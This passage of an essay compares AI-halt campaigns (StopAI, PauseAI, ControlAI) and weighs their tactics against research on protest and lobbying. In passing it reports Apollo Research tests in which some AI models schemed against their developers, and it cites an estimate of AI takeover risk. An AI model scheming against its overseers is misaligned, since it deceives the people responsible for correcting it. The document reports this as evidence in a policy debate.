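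The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and one of the best-known researchers in AI, who testified for the defence. It rejected the necessity argument all the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*, and in June 2026 it convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
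- refusing to disperse at a riot.

Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that the judge then dismissed the first count because of First Amendment issues. If so, three convictions remain, although press reports in August still listed all four.

Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but the jurors could have reached it without thinking Russell was wrong. Under California law, necessity requires an emergency and the lack of any adequate legal alternative. A juror could have accepted that superintelligence is dangerous and still thought that a padlock on one door would not prevent it, or that Kaufmyn could have protested from the pavement. PauseAI's existence does not help StopAI's case, since it shows that people with the same fear can act on it lawfully.

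The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven. She also had to pay fines and fees or work them off with 128 hours of community service. The judge ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which Mishaan planned to challenge. Gazetteer SF's account of the sentence mentions no appeal against the conviction.

Reichstadter and Kirchner faced charges over the same protests. Police arrested Reichstadter again in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI, and he was still awaiting trial in February 2026. Kirchner had disappeared by then. Coverage of Kaufmyn's case gives no outcome for either man.

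Kaufmyn entered jail on 14 August 2026. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with StopAI, suggested that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", as quoted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. The comparison is generous. Parks's arrest mattered because organisers in Montgomery were ready to turn it into a bus boycott that tens of thousands of people joined. About 20 people came to StopAI's press conference on the first day of the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that turned up after receiving the press release. The jailing was covered much more widely, including in Britain and India. StopAI was therefore partly right that sacrifice attracts attention, but it had no organisation able to make much use of that attention.

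StopAI is turning to City Hall, and Kaufmyn hopes to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of San Francisco's board of supervisors, whom she knows from her years at City College. Even if she won over the whole board, it could not impose a national ban.

### Kirchner's disappearance

StopAI has said throughout that it is nonviolent, as did its founders, but in November 2025 one of them apparently changed his mind about nonviolence. Most public information about the first few days afterward comes from other members of the group.

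Matthew Hall, whom StopAI had elected leader in October, wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. According to Hall and Kaufmyn, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting on 16 November after an argument about wording. Hall says Kirchner came to him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Hall also says Kirchner apologised the next day but told him that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". StopAI expelled Kirchner and told the police it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

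On Friday 21 November, members found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty. Late that morning someone called the police about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told its staff to stay inside, as WIRED reported. The suspect's name can be heard on a recording of police radio, along with an allegation that he might have bought weapons. Goldman reports that callers said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". The police later warned that he could be armed and dangerous, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

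Much of this is unconfirmed. OpenAI's security team wrote that day that it saw no sign of an active threat. StopAI said it knew of no specific threat anyone had made. City Journal noted that it was unclear whether the man in the emergency call was Kirchner. Nobody was attacked at OpenAI, and no court has tested the allegations about the assault or the threats. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and nobody in StopAI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began.

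StopAI warned the major AI companies about Kirchner and publicly disavowed his actions. Its statement ended with a message to him that included the words "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." At least one reader thought the message was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety. PauseAI US condemned the reported threat and stressed that StopAI was a separate organisation that it did not work with, but acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner, in February 2024, before StopAI existed.

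### The attack on Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in the April 2026 firebombing, belonged to neither group. Prosecutors accuse the 20-year-old from Texas of setting fire to a gate at Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Court filings quote writings in which he warned of "impending extinction". On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to WSLS's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer says he was having a mental health crisis and that the case is "a property crime, at best". The judge ordered a mental health evaluation. Moreno-Gama also faces federal charges.

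He had a limited connection to the campaign groups. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages on its forum over two years and that none explicitly called for violence, though one from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." StopAI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting. These details come from the groups themselves.

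Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He fears that ignoring their concerns would increase resentment. StopAI's Valerie Sizemore argues that nonviolent organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

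Two cases are too few to settle this. Kirchner had a nonviolent outlet and, according to Hall, lost faith in it because progress was slow. That should worry a group whose plan promises quick results. But his fellow activists noticed the change and alerted the police, which nobody could have done for a man acting alone. Moreno-Gama's question on the forum shows the limit of a ban on violent talk. The ban kept him from discussing violence there but, if the charges are true, did not stop him from planning it.

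### Do radicals help or hurt the moderates?

Even an unpopular StopAI might help bring about a halt if it made PauseAI look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines found that outside funding for moderate civil rights organisations rose as more militant ones became prominent. But other events in the 1960s could also have caused the rise, so later researchers turned to experiments.

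Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and another faction of the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. When that faction used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims did not have this effect. This suggests that StopAI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI look moderate, and that any benefit would have to come from StopAI's blockades.

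The findings on the radicals themselves are much worse for StopAI. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants read about or watched mild or extreme protests. The extreme ones included blocking highways and vandalising property, and the causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme action reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Participants saw the action as immoral and so identified less with the people doing it. The dilemma is that the same action may still bring attention and put pressure on institutions.

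Violence by protesters can even increase support for their opponents. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg gave 800 participants accounts of clashes between anti-racist protesters and white nationalists. When the anti-racists used violence, they lost support and the white nationalists gained some.

These results are compatible because the experiments measure support for different groups. Participants in *The activist's dilemma* judged the movement that had taken the extreme action, while those in the flank experiments judged a separate, moderate group, with a radical one for comparison. A blockade could therefore make people like StopAI less and PauseAI more. Its effect on support for a halt is harder to predict and may depend on which group people associate with the idea.

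Experiments like these also make people pay attention to a description they might otherwise never have come across. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in a real campaign in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

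The 2.6-point increase is small, about the margin of error of a single poll of that size, though interviewing the same people twice makes the comparison more precise. The lack of a control group is a larger weakness, and it was unavoidable because the whole country could see the news. The UN climate summit in Egypt took place the same month and may have raised support for environmental groups independently of Just Stop Oil. I think the study modestly supports the experiments, and that the effect can probably occur outside the laboratory.

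The British groups were also better known and easier to tell apart than the AI groups. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was a familiar organisation with a quite different name. StopAI struggles to get reporters to its events, and few people know PauseAI well enough to compare the two. When the attack on Altman's home brought both groups wide attention, reporters asked Elmore about her connection to the suspect, and she told Goldman that her group was being "smeared". People who cannot tell the groups apart are more likely to blame the whole movement, as the participants in *The activist's dilemma* did.

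Actual violence would probably be worse still. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Armed groups fighting for the same cause did not make these campaigns more successful, and their presence was associated with lower public participation, which was itself associated with failure. The campaigns mostly sought to bring down governments or end occupations, so the comparison with AI is loose. But PauseAI's plan depends on ordinary people feeling safe enough to join, and it has more to lose from another firebombing than it could gain by looking moderate in comparison.

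## ControlAI's case for briefing lawmakers directly

The MEP in PauseAI's story believes the expert and still does nothing. ControlAI thinks most politicians don't yet believe in the danger because nobody has told them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, a problem it calls the awareness gap. Lawmakers cannot act on a danger they have never heard of, and meeting them to describe it plainly takes little effort. If hardly anyone is holding such meetings, each one could do a lot of good.

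The evidence comes mainly from ControlAI's own meetings with lawmakers, more than 300 of them by April 2026. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that usually nobody had explained extinction risk to these lawmakers before. Most had also never heard of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituency work, so nobody in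 the office has time to read research.

ControlAI blames the experts for this. According to Miotti and his co-authors, many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction in private but avoid the subject in public. Sam Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When a US senator asked whether he had jobs in mind, Altman did not correct him and talked about employment. Politicians who learn of the 2023 statement find it odd that people who fear annihilation would sign one sentence and then go quiet.

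ControlAI overstates how neglected the work was when it writes that no one had genuinely tried its plan. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023. Lawmakers may also be paying more attention to existential risk from AI. In April 2026 a discussion among members of a US congressional subcommittee "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Rep. Min's website. But the members also worried about AI-generated pornography and chatbots handling government data, so a lawmaker can be anxious about AI without having heard ControlAI's case.

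### Alfour's charge against the policy groups

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, divides political work into four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. He argues that most think tanks mistakenly treat persuasion as the hard step. They worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can take without seeming extreme, so they talk about milder risks and lawmakers never hear about extinction.

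In Alfour's experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers already want to stay alive. ControlAI mostly skips it and works on the other three steps.

The "spectre" in Alfour's title is the AI safety community's tendency to choose respectable alternatives to telling people about the risk of extinction. Investors can put money into Anthropic, engineers can join a company's safety team or test its models, and policy specialists can join think tanks that almost never mention extinction to lawmakers. Alfour thinks these choices, though each is defensible, together left the public and politicians uninformed for a decade. He includes ControlAI's own early campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, which talked about extinction among many other things. ControlAI then raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence, but began it with traditional methods,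 whose results he calls unclear.

Examples of the milder style are easy to find. The takeaways in the Center for AI Policy's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024) are about dual-use risks, such as a helpful AI that could also design weapons, and keeping the United States competitive. A member of Congress could have agreed with all of them, and none mentions that anyone wanted a halt.

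Alfour is less convincing on persuasion. Almost everyone cares about extinction, but they may still doubt that superintelligence would cause it or be unwilling to make large sacrifices to prevent it. One reader of his essay pointed out that many important people seemed to have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for a halt, and little had changed. ControlAI's briefings also contain a good deal of persuasion.

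### From a cold email to a speech in parliament

Under the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI writes its policies and then takes them to everyone relevant, including ministers, civil servants and journalists. In Britain it began with parliamentarians.

ControlAI had no contacts in parliament. García Martínez first looked for members with an interest in AI, which was slow. She then found that cold emails worked better than she had expected. She followed up repeatedly, and says that nobody was angry and some people thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask which colleague she should see next.

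A briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. García Martínez avoids opening with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, since she has no authority to make it. She shows the parliamentarian the 2023 statement, explains who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the chief executives on the list. Having established that serious people are worried, she explains why:

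- Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data, and even its developers cannot read off how it works. ControlAI's slogan for this is that AI is "grown, not built".
- In tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, some models schemed against their developers. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs such behaviour.
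- Companies must show that a bridge, a drug or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it, and ControlAI asks why AI should be different.

She also brings recent press articles and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that AI systems are safe before release. She uses these to show that voters care, because parliamentarians engage more with an issue when they see that it matters to their constituents. So ControlAI also makes some use of public pressure in its briefings.

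García Martínez has prepared answers to doubts raised by parliamentarians and their staff. If someone suspects that chief executives are exaggerating the danger to attract investment, she points to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who risked losing millions of dollars in equity. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. García Martínez suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent harm. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She has no quick answer to that, though concrete examples of worrying AI behaviour help a little.

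By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that a parliamentarian's party mattered less than she had expected, and that having a background in computing or a child working in technology often mattered more. She recommends giving every party the same message, in words parliamentarians can repeat when colleagues ask why they signed. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began mentioning possible next steps earlier. She warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she judges it by whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to host an event.

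ControlAI therefore asks for a signature at the end of each briefing. The signatures are meant to create common knowledge, so that lawmakers know about the danger and know that their colleagues do too. The first supporters were the hardest to win because they had no colleagues to join. After 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues to ControlAI, and more constituents wrote to their MPs through its website. PauseAI also thinks politicians are afraid of being wrong alone, but it wants voters to give them support, while ControlAI relies more on other politicians.

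Next, ControlAI asks supportive lawmakers to speak publicly, and then to question ministers, call debates or propose amendments. It runs this process like a sales funnel, tracking a number for each stage that even a new graduate can work to increase. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

The numbers are much better evidence of the campaign's activity than of its influence. ControlAI counts a speech about extinction as a result if it has briefed the speaker, even though the speaker might have given the speech anyway. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI also drew parliamentarians to the subject.

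### What the British supporters signed

ControlAI's UK statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the UK to secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

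| | Direct Institutional Plan | UK statement |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ban on deliberately developing it | A security threat, but no ban |
| Precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking | Ban | Not mentioned |
| Before running an AI | Company must show it will not use forbidden capabilities | Not mentioned |
| Advanced AI development | Licence required | "Binding regulation" of an unspecified kind |
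| International action | Treaty built on national laws | No treaty |

Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's statement agree to much less than a halt. The sentence on extinction describes what other people have said, so a lawmaker can sign it without sharing their fear. A law requiring companies to report safety tests could satisfy the request for regulation. Labour had also promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so its MPs were only asking their own government to keep that promise.

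The bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, which ControlAI drafted, goes much further. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill's definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The government would also monitor and restrict anything that could materially contribute to building such a system.

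García Martínez describes the milder statement as a stage in the campaign. As parliamentarians came to understand the problem, ControlAI could talk to them about a prohibition, and some began to call for one. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that month to ask him to support Sobel's ban. Their letter is much better evidence of support for a halt than the signatures on the milder statement.

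### How backbenchers are supposed to produce a global ban

Backbenchers do not negotiate treaties, so ControlAI's strategy depends on their influencing the government. Miotti and his co-authors think the executive branch seldom takes a bold position on its own and mostly follows "prevailing social currents". Ministers hear from colleagues, advisers and family, read the news, watch the polls and depend on parliament's confidence. Informed backbenchers are one of these influences, and the strategy assumes that enough of the others will come to push ministers in the same direction.

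This is a demanding assumption, and the three authors accept that a government would ignore, or even purge, a small faction calling for a ban. They want awareness throughout society, so ControlAI also buys advertising, briefs journalists and has begun to organise local supporters. They want people to be aware of the risk of extinction in particular, because they expect vague dislike of AI to produce half-measures. They think the environmental movement lost its focus in this way and ended up opposing nuclear power. They avoid campaigns like PauseAI's on jobs, which uses one worry to introduce another.

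Convinced governments would then form a coalition. ControlAI assumes that a government that understands superintelligence will see it as a threat to everyone rather than a prize to win first. If the technology would kill its owners along with everybody else, countries share an interest in stopping it, and no one has an inherent reason to oppose the campaign.

A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, another title for the plan, thought history suggested that briefing lawmakers could backfire. The reader argued that Elon Musk's worry about AI led him to help start OpenAI, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become may want it for military and social control. A co-author replied that Altman was an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei a researcher, so each carried on with his own trade, while democratic decisions involve many more people, which should favour caution.

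That reply works better for parliaments than for armies, because part of an army's job is to acquire weapons before its rivals do. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments become more willing to restrict AI, even at an economic cost, once they see it as a security matter. But that view could also make them more willing to race. A defence minister who accepts that superintelligence would be powerful, but doubts that it would be uncontrollable, has a reason to build it. ControlAI therefore needs her to accept both claims, and raising awareness is not enough to achieve that.

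The last step is to turn a coalition into an enforced prohibition. ControlAI prioritizes the G7, which it says includes all the most powerful countries that it is confident can be influenced democratically. Amadori and his co-authors have also proposed a binding agreement among middle powers. Either the United States and China must decide that a ban serves their interests, or the coalition must be strong enough to deter any country that stays out. The second option looks very difficult without the United States, and ControlAI has no comparable way of reaching China's leaders.

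Miotti and his co-authors put the chance of an international ban at about 10% if ControlAI had $50 million a year, and say the number comes mostly from gut feeling. They list six conditions:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its estimates, such as those for the reach of its advertising, hold up.
3. Its methods work at the larger scale, and it can keep raising money.
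4. The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that champion a ban act on a correct understanding of the danger.
6. The major powers join, or the coalition can deter them.

If the six conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68% for all six to have a 10% chance of holding, since 0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10. In fact they are correlated, because a country that cares intensely about extinction is also more likely to negotiate. Even so, 68% seems high for the fourth and the sixth. One commenter thought the authors were enormously overestimating their chances and asked for their record as forecasters.

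### Are the signatures worth anything?

A sceptical reader of Alfour's essay counted 35 of the 650 MPs in the Commons among the campaign's 112 supporters at the time. The reader searched for what five of them had said about AI and found that only Ben Lake had spoken about superintelligence. The others had talked about deepfakes or data centres, or had said nothing. According to the same discussion, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of AI chatbots, so it may be quite easy to collect about 35 names for a statement critical of AI.

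Alfour replied that he was answering experts who had said politicians could not even hear about extinction. The signatures are good evidence against that view. Staffers and MPs had wrongly told García Martínez that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". But Alfour also claimed to have "strong direct evidence" that the approach works, and signing a statement is too easy to show that a politician would make a sacrifice for the cause. Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wants a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. The plan is sensible, and its value depends on how many signatories take the harder steps.

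The sceptical reader also doubted that debates in the House of Lords matter, since the Lords have little power and debate several subjects every working day. ControlAI partly agrees about individual lawmakers. Alfour says most can do very little alone, so his staff must find a suitable action for each. García Martínez has also briefed the prime minister's office, and ControlAI plans more work with the executive. For now the government has refused the 70 parliamentarians' request, saying a ban is not the right approach. If ministers refused after hearing the case for a ban, ignorance does not explain their decision.

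### Blunt warnings and quiet advice

A blunt warning could still damage ControlAI's credibility in ways that signatures don't show. Politicians who find talk of extinction absurd may decline the meeting, and those who attend may be too polite to voice their doubts. The warning might also leave other people, such as officials, unable to raise smaller risks without sounding like campaigners. ControlAI has no data on either possibility.

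ControlAI's reply is partly moral. Alfour thinks that people who believe in extinction risk and advise governments without saying so clearly are being dishonest, whether or not their caution works. The same standard raises questions about ControlAI's own past. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called its old deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected the real aim was to slow AI down. Miotti and his co-authors say the campaign was sincere and that ControlAI has worked exclusively on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

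The case for quiet expert advice is that it can win useful measures without a public fight. Alfour's sceptical reader favoured more money for Britain's AI Security Institute, better tests of AI models and research that detects when they misbehave. A minister can approve these without believing that humanity is in danger, and the measures may produce evidence that later convinces her. Lake's speech and ControlAI's briefings both draw heavily on Apollo's experiments, so experts who seldom speak to politicians have already helped the campaign.

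Alfour thinks this work does not address the main problem while companies are racing to build superintelligence. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies make roughly today's efforts, and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that includes a slowdown. If he is roughly right, advisers who win only small improvements leave most of the danger in place. His estimates don't measure how likely briefings are to produce such an agreement.

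ControlAI also accepts smaller measures. Rep. Lieu's office lists it among the supporters of a US bill that would require a way to shut down dangerous AI systems. Its disagreement with quiet advisers is therefore mostly about what to tell a lawmaker when asking for such a measure. ControlAI would tell her that the measure falls far short of what is needed. An adviser who leaves that out may get the measure sooner but give her no reason to go further.

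## Whether lawmakers lack information or a reason to act

ControlAI and PauseAI disagree about what lawmakers do after a good briefing. ControlAI expects many of them to take some public step, while PauseAI expects them to agree and then do nothing, like the MEP in its story. These predictions differ even though a lawmaker could easily be unaware of the danger and also have no reason to act on it.

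| | If lawmakers lack information | If lawmakers lack a reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Many lawmakers take a public position after a briefing, even if no voter has contacted them | They agree in private and sign only what costs them little |
| Bills | Informed members introduce bills, and ministers follow as more colleagues learn of the danger | A few enthusiasts introduce bills, which then stall |
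| Votes | Support rises with the number of members who have had a briefing | Support rises with the number of organised voters and falls when industry objects |

No legislature has yet held a final vote on a halt, so evidence about votes has to come from other issues. In several experiments in American state legislatures, political scientists randomly chose which members would hear from voters or lobbyists. Random selection matters because campaigners normally approach the people most likely to agree with them, which makes their work look more effective than it is.

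### Messages from voters

In 2009 Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published a test of an email campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners, he randomly split 120 state legislators into two groups, and the campaign's software directed supporters' emails to only one. That group supported the policy more in two pivotal votes. *Writing your representatives*, an essay on the value of such campaigns, puts the difference at 20 percentage points from an average of three emails each, though a footnote gives 12.

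Three emails is a startlingly small number, even though a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The estimate is also very uncertain. Suppose there were 60 legislators in each group and about half would have supported the policy anyway. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move the result, would be roughly

√(0.25/60 + 0.25/60) ≈ 0.09,

or nine points. A measured difference of 20 points would then fit a true effect of anything from about 2 points to 38. Bergan had two votes to work with, which helps a little, but small trials with striking results are also more likely to reach print than small trials without them.

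*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2015) describes an experiment in Michigan. In 2011 a coalition wanted the state to pass a bill requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short account of the bill and of the teenager whose suicide had prompted it, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. The state's 148 legislators were randomly assigned to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

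The number of calls made no detectable difference. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely on most subjects that a handful of calls is enough. This is encouraging for PauseAI's British branch, which hopes for 20 volunteers in every constituency. A district in Michigan's lower house has about 90,000 people, close to the roughly 100,000 in a British constituency. The Michigan callers were not even volunteers, but people who had agreed to a stranger's request by phone.

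But the bill was an easy one. Bergan notes that bullying got little media coverage and that the parties had no settled positions on it, and he expects smaller effects on more prominent and polarising issues. A conservative Christian group opposed the bill, as did Republicans who thought it would promote gay rights, but no rich industry was trying to stop it. The bill was also already heading for a vote, so legislators had to choose a side and a few calls could tip them. A lawmaker who wants a halt must first get a bill written and persuade colleagues to give it time, which is much more work than voting yes.

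Members of larger legislatures are also harder to sway with a few emails. Members of the US Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing your representatives*. The three emails in New Hampshire amounted to about one for every thousand constituents. The same rate in a US House district of some 760,000 people would take about 760 emails, fewer than a member typically received in a week. Nobody has shown that the effect scales with population in this way.

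Email has also become so cheap that the number of messages is a poor measure of how much people care. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that ten thousand emails now cost a campaign about as much as a hundred, and that legislators' offices have had to find new ways to handle the many duplicates. This makes PauseAI's one-minute email tool and ControlAI's similar one less likely to sway legislators.

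ControlAI's own results with email look modest. In a May 2026 assessment of its British campaign, lgonza and a co-author report that UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which on their own had brought in an estimated five to ten of its parliamentary supporters, or about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, but they were arguing for funding briefings, so they had no particular reason to overstate what email achieved. Still, signing a new statement on extinction takes more initiative than voting for a bill against bullying, and the emails may have made some members more willing to accept a meeting.

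### What lawmakers know about their voters

Lawmakers may also not know what their own voters think. In the summer of 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session of the legislature (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

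It is hard to say which side this supports. Information changed votes, as ControlAI would expect, but the information was about voters' opinions, and legislators changed their votes because they wanted to follow those opinions. No voter had to write a letter or come to a meeting. If legislators respond the same way on AI, a campaign could get some of what PauseAI wants by polling individual constituencies, which would be much quicker than organising them. ControlAI's briefers already show parliamentarians a national poll, but an MP can assume that her own constituency is different.

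One reason for caution is that the New Mexico vote was about state spending, so a legislator could follow local opinion without taking on a powerful industry. Another is that an MP who learned that their voters were relaxed about AI might do less than before.

ControlAI hopes that lawmakers who understand the danger will tell their colleagues, but the New Mexico experiment is no longer a reason to expect this. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed the experiment and concluded that legislators had passed the survey results on, which made the total effect about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. He published a correction in 2016 because a coding error had made every legislator look equally close to every other in ideology. Without the error, there was not enough evidence that indirect exposure changed anyone's behaviour. Spillovers may still happen, and García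 Martínez says that ControlAI's supporters do introduce colleagues.

Lawmakers do not necessarily look at information they are offered. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 US legislators to view data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% of offices did so in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, according to a summary by PoliSciData, and those that looked became no more accurate about what their voters wanted. A personal briefing is much harder to ignore than a link to a website, which favours ControlAI's method of following up until it gets a meeting. However, the results also cast doubt on whether lawmakers absorb the facts they see.

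### What a lobbyist's information does

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran the closest thing to a trial of ControlAI's method, four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They worked with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 and randomly chose which legislators would receive the lobbyists' research on pending bills. The research did not make legislators detectably more supportive of the bills in any of the four experiments.

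One of the experiments closely resembles what ControlAI does. A disabled veteran who had interned in a southern legislature and still campaigned there arranged private meetings with legislators about bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers then counted how often legislators cosponsored a bill, which means publicly adding their names to it.

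| | Share of possible cosponsorships that legislators made | Difference from no briefing, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 16.3% | |
| Briefing by the advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points (standard error 2.1) |
| Briefing by the staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points (standard error 3.1) |

The adjustment matters because two bills that were already popular were, by chance, assigned mostly to the staffer. Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information persuades lawmakers when it comes from a nonpartisan insider but not when it comes from an advocate. That may be true, and an earlier experiment with the same staffer found an effect of about five points. But the staffer's effect here, four points with a standard error of three, could easily be due to chance. The advocate's result is more informative, because the range within two standard errors of it runs from about −5 to +3 points.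 His meetings therefore probably had a much smaller effect than Bergan and Cole found for phone calls.

The other three experiments are weaker tests. Lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. In two of the experiments, legislators in the comparison group got the same request without the attached page of research, so the comparison shows only the effect of adding the research. In the last one, nobody in either group tweeted.

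ControlAI could fairly reply that the advocate was adding detail to subjects legislators already knew, such as veterans and student aid, while ControlAI says it is telling them about a danger they have never heard of. The first news of a danger should matter more than another fact about a familiar subject. The experiments also began after the bills were written. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when lawmakers are deciding what to work on and what a bill should contain, and ControlAI does most of its work at that stage.

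Two further experiments favour PauseAI's view a little more. Alan Yan compared phone calls to state legislators from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. The staff calls had no effect on the legislators' votes, but there was some evidence that the constituents' calls did. Christian Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislative staff on an education budget raised their legislators' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. If personal relationships matter that much, a 45-minute briefing is only a first step, and an industry that can afford to take staffers to dinner for years has an advantage.

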